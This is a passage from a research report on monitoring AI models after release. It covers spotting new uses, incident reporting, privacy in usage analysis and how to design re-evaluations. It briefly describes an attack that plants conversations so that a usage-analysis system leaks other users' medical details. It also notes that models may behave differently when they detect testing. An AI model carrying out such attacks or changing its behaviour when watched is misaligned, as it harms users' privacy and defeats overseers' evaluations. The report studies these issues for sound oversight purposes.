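People also try more things as they get used to a chatbot. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months as in their first four weeks. This count is cumulative, so it can only go up, and the doubling doesn't show that their habits had changed that much. Chatterji and colleagues think people who joined ChatGPT years ago now send more messages because the models improved and because users were "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities", but their data can't separate these two causes.

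### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be how many of the harms that emerged after release had appeared in developers' risk assessments. Researchers could take the assessments developers wrote before release, wait two years, and record the serious harms that followed. They would then sort the harms by whether the developer had tested for them, mentioned them without testing, or not mentioned them. If developers had mentioned most of the harms but not tested for them, better testing priorities before release could prevent many such harms. If most were missing from the assessments, the case for re-evaluating models after release would be much stronger.

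The closest thing to such a count is based on companies' reports to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 44.8% of cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. The figure was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% for harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

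This is weak evidence about foresight, because companies have to tell investors only about risks that matter to investors, and they may have foreseen harms that they left out. The 44.8% may also be too high, since almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A warning that "our AI may produce harmful content" would have covered a chatbot that told a student to die, but it wouldn't have helped anyone design a test.

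*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) that had a section on risks, and found that about 85% contained no substantive information about risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that records of harm are hard to compare because organisations define, categorise and report incidents inconsistently.

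Researchers would also need to stop developers from scoring well by listing every possible use. *RiskLens* (2026) describes tools that make long lists easy to produce. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the AI Act's risk levels, and Farsight suggests uses and harms while someone is building an application. A developer could use such tools to list 5,000 uses, and nearly every later harm would come from a use on the list. In a fairer test, the developer would rank the uses before release, and researchers would then count how many serious harms came from the top 50.

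The European Commission's AI Office is well placed to start the count, because it receives the full risk reports from developers that follow the EU code and could compare them with later incidents without publishing either. But the code covers only systemic risks, so the count would probably leave out most cases of emotional reliance and bad voting advice.

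## Who can see a new use when it appears?

Some uses will surprise developers however well they prepare. A rule that requires a new evaluation when use changes works only if somebody can see the change. Suppose people start photographing wild mushrooms and asking an assistant whether they are safe to eat. The developer never tested the assistant for this, and a wrong answer could kill someone. At first, only the foragers know about the use, and they have no reason to report it.

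Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish three kinds of information about a released model:

- Integration and usage information covers which products and industries use the model. It might show that two hiking apps have been among its customers since spring.
- Application usage information covers what people do with those products, such as how many send photos of mushrooms.
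- Impact and incident information covers the effects, such as poisonings.

Each kind is much less useful alone. A poison centre that gets more calls may blame a wet autumn, and a developer that notices more mushroom photos doesn't know whether anyone fell ill. Different parties hold the three kinds, so Stein and colleagues want governments to help connect them.

### What each party sees

A developer can offer a model in its own app, sell access through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send the model requests, or publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. The table shows roughly what each party can see in each case.

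| Party | Developer's own app | Paid access | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations and account records | Requests and answers, unless a contract stops it from keeping them | Little beyond download numbers |
| Cloud host | Usually the developer is the host | Requests and answers, with limits on what it may do with them | The same if the model runs on its servers, nothing if it runs on a private computer |
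| Integrator | Not involved | Conversations in its own product | Conversations in its own product |
| Deployer | Use through work accounts | Use in its own work, and some of the results | Use in its own work, and some of the results |
| User | Their own conversations and what happened next | The same | The same |
| Regulator | Published figures, complaints and any records it can demand | The same, but spread over more companies | Mainly surveys, complaints and incident reports |

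With paid access, the developer may process every request and still not understand the use. It might receive a photo with the words "What is this?" and not know whether the sender is a botany student or someone making dinner. The hiking app's maker knows more about the setting but sees only its own customers. Deployers can also miss uses. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues pointed out that staff with an approved AI tool at work may still use personal accounts for some questions.

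Downloadable models are the hardest to observe. Nobody else sees what a person does with a copy on a laptop, although if a company runs one on a rented server, the cloud host still handles the data. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found little evidence that anyone tracked and shared how people use such models.

### What has become visible since 2024

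In 2024, Stein and colleagues wrote that governments and the public knew very little about how people used AI. Much more is now public about consumer chatbots, largely because developers have analysed their own records, as Chatterji and colleagues did for ChatGPT. But that study left out business accounts and people who weren't logged in, as United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out.

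Outside researchers have also begun to investigate their own questions about how people use AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, without seeing the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

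Anthropic's partnerships with independent researchers are valuable but too slow to give early warning of a new use. They began in February 2026 and covered conversations from April and May, but Anthropic did not publish the first results until August. That would be too late to warn about a use that lasted only one mushroom season, for example. The pilot also excluded business customers and companies that pay for access to the model, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

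Public data can sometimes reveal a new use earlier. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 tools that people had published for AI agents, such as tools for editing files or sending money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use, estimated from downloads. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its own app and eight months before OpenAI did. UK financial authorities took part in a trial that used this method to watch for agents that make payments.

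The method doesn't require access to anyone's conversations, and it can detect agents that run on downloadable models. But a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and many uses need no tool, so foragers who use only a chat window would not appear in this data.

### Counting a use that already has a name

Once a developer knows what to look for, it can count the conversations that involve a use with a classifier, which is software that sorts conversations into categories. Staff first define the use and decide how to treat borderline cases, such as a question about mushrooms from a supermarket. They then train or instruct a model to apply the definition, compare its decisions with people's, and run it on a sample of conversations.

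OpenAI measured signs of distress in a similar way, using definitions that outside clinicians had reviewed. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Six months after the GPT-4o update revealed a gap in its standard safety tests, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to those tests for future models.

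Uses that make up a very small share of conversations are hard to measure. Suppose 0.15% of a million conversations are about whether a wild mushroom is safe, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, such as questions about mushroom soup. It would flag about 11,300 conversations, of which only 1,350 would be about whether a wild mushroom is safe.

| | About wild mushrooms | About something else | Total |
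|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier makes few mistakes on any one kind of conversation. Real cases are so rare that 1% of the other conversations far outnumber them. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

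False positives matter less for confirming that the use exists than for deciding whether it has passed a threshold. To confirm that it exists, staff could read 200 flagged conversations and expect to find about 24 that really are about wild mushrooms. For the threshold decision, the raw count of flagged conversations would be badly misleading, because 1.1% of conversations are flagged but only 0.15% are about wild mushrooms.

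Raw counts also measure growth poorly. If the number of real cases doubled to 3,000, the total number of flags would rise by only 12%, to 12,670. If a popular soup recipe instead raised the rate of false flags from 1% to 1.2%, the total would rise by 18% with no change in foraging. A trigger based on the total number of flags could therefore miss a doubling in real cases but go off when only false flags had increased.

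A better trigger would use a corrected estimate. If staff checked 1,000 random flags every month, a doubling in use would raise the share of correct flags from about 12% to 21%, which would be hard to miss. Staff would also need to look for cases the classifier had missed. This is much more work because only about one in 6,600 unflagged conversations is a real case. Without this second check, use could seem to shrink if foragers started phrasing their questions in ways the classifier missed.

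Whoever writes the trigger also has to choose what to count. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. Only the first figure would exceed a threshold of 0.1%.

### Finding a use that nobody has named

A truly new use has no classifier, because nobody has thought to build one. Existing classifiers might count the mushroom questions under "cooking" or "plants and animals", where a few thousand more would be hard to notice. The developer needs a method that sorts conversations without a predefined list of categories.

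Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
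3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary.
4. The system arranges what may be thousands of groups under broader headings.
5. An analyst explores the result, for example by sorting the groups by size or growth.

If enough people ask about mushrooms, a group with a title like "Identify wild mushrooms from photos" may appear under a heading about nature, even if nobody thought of that use in advance.

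In a test on 19,476 made-up conversations, the system put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Grouping conversations can also expose errors in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic also used the system in the months before the 2024 US general elections. It had Claude select conversations about US politics and voting, then grouped them. Many groups were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system, but some led Anthropic to check more closely and remove accounts, mostly for campaign work that its rules prohibit. This worked well because Anthropic knew that an election was coming and could choose the topic, whereas it would have had no such reason to select conversations about mushrooms.

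With a random sample, analysts don't have to choose a topic in advance, but they can miss new uses because these start small. Suppose the system analyses 250,000 conversations and drops any group with fewer than 50 to protect privacy. If one conversation in 10,000 is about wild mushrooms, the sample will contain about 25 of them, which will be dropped or included in a broader group. On a service with a billion conversations a month, analysts would be unable to identify 100,000 mushroom conversations a month as a separate use.

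Larger samples would help, and they are cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so ten million would cost roughly $4,900. Analysts' time is a bigger obstacle than money, because somebody still has to notice one odd group among thousands and decide that it matters.

The groups can also be wrong. Anthropic removed all the results of one question from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. It also warns that asking what went wrong in every conversation will turn up a problem in all of them. Such errors are hard to catch when researchers can't read the conversations. Even accurate groups show only what people typed, not what they did afterward.

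Changes in one person's use are even harder to see. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's conversations change over time, raises the possibility that people who use the same assistant every day gradually consult it about more sensitive matters. An analyst would have to follow the same people for months to detect this. Anthropic draws a new sample for each outside study, which protects users but rules out such research.

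### Surveys and user reports

Researchers can survey people whatever model they use, including one on their own laptop, and ask what they did with the answer. Surveys work well for common uses, as the University of Amsterdam's survey on voting advice showed. They are nearly useless for rare ones. If 0.15% of the population used AI for foraging, a survey of 2,000 people would include about three of them. Surveys also miss any use the questionnaire doesn't mention, unless it includes an open question and respondents happen to think of that use.

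Users can report problems directly, but those who do are unlikely to be typical. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A forager who got a wrong answer but threw the mushroom away would have no reason to complain. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers usually offer ways to send feedback but rarely publish summaries of what they receive.

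### Incidents as a signal

An incident can reveal a use that every other method missed. If a hospital treats a family for mushroom poisoning and they show the doctor their chat with a model, that one case may be enough to justify testing the model. But such cases reach the public haphazardly, often through the news.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how little incident data can reveal about frequency. Its question is how many conversations per year involve AI systems encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users seeking support. Two incidents from 2024 matched, both individual suicides. The 12 matches from 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories.

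By comparison, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% would mean 150,000 people a week on a service with 100 million weekly users. The two figures measure different things, because most of those people may have received a good answer. But no one can tell from a dozen mixed reports whether bad answers are becoming more common.

Mandatory reporting should produce better data. The EU code, whose full text Zacherl reproduces, sets deadlines for developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

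| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm, even without proof. They must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The report must include any related patterns they have found through monitoring, such as near misses. One poisoning could therefore lead the developer to start counting questions about mushrooms.

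As worded, the list isn't confined to systemic risks, so it could cover a death from a misidentified mushroom. But the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. If someone dies on 1 June and the family finds the chat and contacts the developer on 20 August, the first report is due by 30 August. Under the code, developers should look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news and social media, and make reporting easy for users and other companies, but these steps won't reveal the model's involvement if the family never looks at the phone.

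The incident-reporting scheme is poorly suited to harms that develop slowly. A report has to give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation, but a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year may not be able to name a day when the harm began. Each conversation may look friendly and harmless, and the developer may never have reason to suspect that its model was involved.

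Harms can also be too small to notice in any one person. Suppose a million pupils let an assistant do their homework and each scores two points lower in an exam than they otherwise would have. No pupil could tell, and no teacher would report two lost points as an incident, but the total effect would be large. To find it, researchers would have to compare pupils who used the assistant with similar pupils who didn't. Similarly, discrimination can go unnoticed because a rejected applicant usually can't see how other applicants were treated.

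Incident reports are also no help in finding beneficial uses, which may deserve a test so that more people can rely on them.

### Who should watch, and how often

Rao and colleagues found that the people who do this work have not agreed on who should monitor, or when. For their March 2026 report for NIST, they reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with over 250 participants from government, companies and universities. They sorted monitoring into six kinds:

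- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays reliable
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale impacts on people and society.

New uses have no category of their own. The mushroom questions could appear under human factors as a new group of users, under compliance as a breach of the terms of service, or under large-scale impacts as a rise in poisonings. In a large company, three teams might each see part of the change without any of them recognising it as a new use.

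Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the research literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the subject. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, because children and doctors, for example, face different risks. They also wanted to understand how people's behaviour changed as they used it.

The report found that companies have few established ways to share what they learn. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless a deployer tells them, and a deployer may have privacy or commercial reasons not to. Participants also complained that nobody had much incentive to report incidents and that it was unclear where to report a model's behaviour.

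They had not agreed on timing either. Some asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule, respond to events or do both. The report's list of open questions includes what should trigger a re-evaluation, and whether a developer should stop re-evaluating a model once more powerful ones are in use. Nor had they settled who should do the monitoring and who should fix the problems it reveals.

The participants' comments are good evidence that experts find these questions difficult, but they don't measure how often monitoring fails. The organisers worked from notes of those comments, and the participants already had an interest in monitoring. For new uses, it seems sensible to combine regular searches with searches tied to events. A monthly search for unfamiliar groups would catch some uses that nobody expected, and extra searches before elections and after new features are released would cover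 periods when change is likely.

### Privacy objections

Better monitoring means analysing more of what people say in private. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would stop asking for help if they thought someone was watching. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) warns that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. It mentions, as an option, monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That could reveal a bank's new use of an agent, but it would miss people seeking emotional support, voting advice or information about mushrooms.

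Developers reply that they can study patterns without reading individual conversations. Anthropic says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its employees can't access raw conversations through Clio. This is true of its research, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that its safety investigations drop the minimum group sizes and can link results to accounts, and that a few authorised staff may read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. A developer that finds a dangerous new use may well need to read conversations too, so it can't promise that all monitoring will be done without reading them.

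Summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Anthropic's system by planting conversations designed to make it reveal details from other people's medical chats, which were made up for the test. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn the person's illness in up to 65% of cases, although fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them.

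Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the data it was about to release, and they failed. They worked with finished summaries and couldn't plant conversations beforehand, so their failure doesn't contradict the attack. Anthropic accepts that planting is possible but considers it far too difficult for the likely reward, since an outsider wouldn't know when the sample was being taken or what the researchers were asking. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, might have that information. Their objection becomes more serious as more outsiders take part.

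*Urania* (2025) argues for formal privacy guarantees and proposes a system based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. If the summaries would be almost the same with or without your conversation, nobody can learn much about you from them. This protects the first people to try a new use, but it also makes the use hard to report until more people adopt it. Anthropic's plan to raise the minimum number of users in each group for outside studies would have the same benefit and drawback.

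Nobody has published how long such a delay would be, but developers could measure it. They could rerun their analysis on older conversations at several levels of privacy protection, looking for uses that are now well known, such as voting advice or finding where a photo was taken. For each level, they would record when each use first became visible and how often an attack like the one by Annamalai and colleagues succeeded against made-up users. If raising the minimum group from 50 people to 1,000 delayed discovery by a week, the extra protection would be well worth it. If it delayed discovery by six months, there would be a strong case for letting a few independent researchers see the smaller groups under strict controls. Developers who have deleted the old conversations could add a slowly growing number of made-up ones to a test copy of current data and see when analysts noticed.

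## What can a new evaluation show, and when is it worth its cost?

A duty to re-evaluate a model is only as useful as the test it leads to. Suppose the developer in the mushroom example notices the new use, gives its model a hundred multiple-choice questions about fungi, records a score of 96% and files a report. The developer has met its duty, but still nobody knows whether a forager who sends a blurred photo will get a safe answer.

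### The steps of a re-evaluation

A better test starts with a description of the use and the people involved. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, recommends setting out who the users are, what they want and which tasks they go through to get it. For example, a forager photographs a mushroom, reads the model's answer, and cooks the mushroom or throws it away. An answer good enough for an experienced forager may be dangerous for a beginner who doesn't know to look under the cap.

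*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers test for a typical adult, although children and older people use the same products. It mentions a voice assistant that in 2021 told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, which most adults would have known not to do.

The next step is to list the possible harms. Most obviously, the assistant could call a poisonous mushroom safe, but it could also reassure someone who has already eaten one and needs a doctor. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues check answers for accuracy, safety and usefulness, because an answer can pass on one and fail on another. For example, an answer that gives a mushroom's correct Latin name is accurate, but it is unsafe if it doesn't warn that the species has a deadly lookalike.

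The developer then chooses the test tasks and a comparison, such as a field guide, a specialist or no help at all. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. If 5% of people who use the assistant decide to eat a poisonous mushroom, compared with 8% of those with a field guide and 1% of those who ask a specialist, the assistant helps people who would otherwise have relied on the book but endangers those who would have asked the specialist.

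The developer should also decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because it more often wrongly rated them as likely to reoffend than it did other defendants. The developer of COMPAS replied that, on the same data, the tool was fair by another measure, under which a given score means the same risk for each group.

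The mushroom test could end in a similar argument. Suppose the assistant classifies 1,000 photos, 50 of which show poisonous mushrooms, and makes 30 mistakes. It is right 97% of the time. But if it called 20 of the poisonous mushrooms safe, it missed 40% of them. A company that picked its standard after seeing the results could report the 97%.

The developer should start testing only after that. It should test the assistant as people use it, with the same instructions, filters and photo tools, and then give it to volunteers and ask which mushrooms they would eat. Based on the results, the developer can leave the assistant alone, change it (by having it ask for more photos, for example) or stop it from answering such questions. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues advise teams to set a pass mark for each application according to its risks, rather than use a universal one.

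The last step is to decide what will trigger the next evaluation. For mushrooms, this might be a new version of the model, a doubling in the number of conversations about them, or the first reported poisoning.

### How the form of a question changes the result

Small design choices can change a test's result. In early 2026, a study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In the test, the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

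Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested other models in other formats. In their first experiment, they gave five models the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. Three of the models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but all five recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words.

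The result that had counted against multiple choice reversed when the researchers repeated the exercise with the original study's own cases. On the four clear emergencies, six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% of free-text answers. All of the free-text underestimates recommended same-day care, which the graders counted as not urgent enough. Many free-text answers also depended on something the patient was asked to check first, which a single-message test can't follow up.

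Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that the original figure was wrong for that product. But four emergencies are very few cases from which to calculate a percentage, and a developer that tried only one format would not have known how much its result depended on the format. Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

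### When old results still count

A developer re-evaluating a model can reuse an earlier result if what it measured has not changed and matters in the same way for the new use. For example, if the developer has already tested how well this version of the model recognises plants and fungi in clear photos, it needn't repeat that test. But it can't reuse a finding that office workers usually check the assistant's summaries, because that doesn't show whether foragers check its identifications. Results about the model's basic abilities are easier to reuse than results about a product and its users, which Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe as entirely dependent on the use.

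Results for one version of a model do not reliably predict results for the next. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) asked 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, whether each of 45 cases called for emergency care, ordinary care or self-care. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. A developer could rerun a sample of its old tests on each new version and rely on the old results for the other tests only if the sample's scores match.

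Published test results often lack the details needed to tell whether they still apply to the current product. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, the reports left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the instructions.

### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

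OpenAI went through many of these steps in 2025, after the GPT-4o update had exposed a gap in its tests. It describes defining the possible harms, measuring them, having outside experts check its definitions, changing the model and measuring again. It looked for psychosis and mania as well as suicidal planning and emotional attachment, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts that at 560,000 people a week.

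More than 170 clinicians took part. Some wrote good answers, and others rated the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers to compare older models with the new version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 3 October. OpenAI also built automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and estimated how often answers in real conversations fell short of its standards.

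| Area | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests, August version | October version | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in substandard answers in real use since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

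All three methods show large improvements, but the sizes differ. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of failures fell by almost nine-tenths, from 73% to 8%, while clinicians saw only 39% fewer undesired answers. Part of the gap may exist because the clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o rather than the August version. But OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high automated score partly measures how well the model learned those guides.

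The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. With that much disagreement, a difference of two or three points between versions would mean little, but disagreement is unlikely to explain falls of 39% to 52%.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania did not exist when the August version came out, so the company ran them on that version afterwards. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The low August scores should be interpreted with some care, because OpenAI deliberately built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. For the same reason, the tests may reveal little about new weaknesses in later models.

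The addendum also shows why a developer should rerun unrelated tests after a repair. On a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. The drop may be due to chance, but a company that looked only at its mental health scores would have missed it.

OpenAI has continued this work, reporting in May 2026 on "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. The work covers self-harm and harm to others. In the company's internal testing, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries.

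In April 2026, outside researchers also tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). In one part of the results, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 emergencies but put fewer than half of all the cases at the right level, usually because they overrated the urgency. GPT-4o did as well on emergencies as its successors, although OpenAI's clinicians had judged it much worse in difficult conversations. A single-message test can't detect a model that goes wrong by agreeing with someone for weeks.

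OpenAI's published results from October 2025 don't measure whether users were better off. The company decided what a good answer was, chose the conversations and published the scores. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the improved model encourages human relationships but ends by asking what makes conversations with it feel better than talking to people. OpenAI presents this as a good answer, while Platformer thinks it is an odd way to reduce someone's dependence. Platformer also hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within a year to show whether the harms themselves had become less common.

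In this field, usually only one party reports a given model's results on a given test. Reuel and colleagues found this was true for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test in their collection. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

### Models alone and people using them

Even an accurate score for a model can mislead, because a person has to describe the problem to the model and then act on its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much goes wrong in these steps. The Oxford-led study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

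Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

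| | Models given the scenario directly | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose what to do about as well as the people using a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

Some of the loss happened because people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when they saw the whole scenario. More was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care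 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Cheaper tests would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. The simulated patients' results only weakly predicted which actions real people would choose, and didn't predict which conditions they would name.

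In the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, whose lab ran the study, says that AI has the medical knowledge but people "struggle to get useful advice from it". The study is limited because its participants were not ill and the models it tested are now old. Newer models may do better with real users, but a developer can't tell that from their exam scores.

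### Whether better design closes the gap

Later research suggests that much depends on whether the assistant asks questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary health assistant asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies, while a redesigned one asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of them. The assistant also has to ask the right questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), AI models and junior hospital doctors questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer exchanges.

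Google's *SymptomAI* study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss real symptoms with one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed them before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. The assistant's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

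This is good evidence that better interviewing can deal with missing information. Breda and colleagues checked whether the assistant's five best guesses included the diagnosis users said a health professional had given them. The study doesn't address the other half of the Oxford result, because it didn't measure whether people understood the list or made better decisions with it.

A chatbot can also help real patients with a narrower task. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some used a chatbot that took their medical history and wrote a report for the doctor. Their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 for the others, and they found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Patients, doctors and other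 staff had helped design the chatbot, and a specialist still made the decisions.

A model's old score can't establish whether a new use is safe, though the Oxford study doesn't show that language models are useless to patients.

### When a test is worth its cost

Nobody can run a trial with a thousand people for every new use. A simple rule is to run a test when

probability of serious harm × chance that the test finds the problem × loss avoided > cost of the test.

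Imagine a 5% chance that a new use has a fault that will cause €10 million of harm. A test that costs €200,000 would find the fault 60% of the time, and the developer could then prevent the harm. The expected benefit is 5% × 60% × €10 million, or €300,000, so the test is worth running.

Whether the evaluation is worth its cost depends heavily on how good the test is. With these figures, it must find at least 40% of such faults to cover its €200,000 cost, because 5% × 40% × €10 million = €200,000. A set of exam questions that found 10% of them would be worth €50,000.

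The rule leaves out several things:

- A repair may only partly work. If it prevented half the harm, the benefit in the example would fall to €150,000, less than the cost.
- A test can wrongly condemn a safe use. If that happened to 10% of safe uses and each mistake cost people €2 million in lost benefits, the expected loss would be 95% × 10% × €2 million, or €190,000. The test would no longer be worth running.
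- A good result has value too, because people can rely on the use with more confidence.
- The loss should include harm to everyone affected, not just what the company expects to pay.

The probability of harm is usually the least reliable number. When a use is only a month old, two sensible people could easily estimate the probability at 2% and 10%. The test in the example would be worth €120,000 at 2% and €600,000 at 10%.

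The cost is also uncertain, since evaluators rarely publish what they spend. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, but that excludes the seven doctors, the software and the researchers' own time. Breda and colleagues needed more than 250 hours of clinicians' work to assess 517 cases, which would cost at least €37,500 at an assumed €150 an hour. Paying participants may therefore be one of the smaller costs of testing with people.

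*MedRoundsQA* recommends simulated conversations as a cheaper stage before studies with people. If a simulated test cost €20,000 and found 30% of faults, its net benefit in the example would be €130,000, compared with €100,000 for the €200,000 test with people. Adding the second test might raise the share of faults found from 30% to 60%, but the extra €150,000 of benefit would not cover its cost. If the possible harm were €100 million, the extra benefit would be €1.5 million, and the developer should go on to test with people.

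## How duties, information and control are divided along the supply chain

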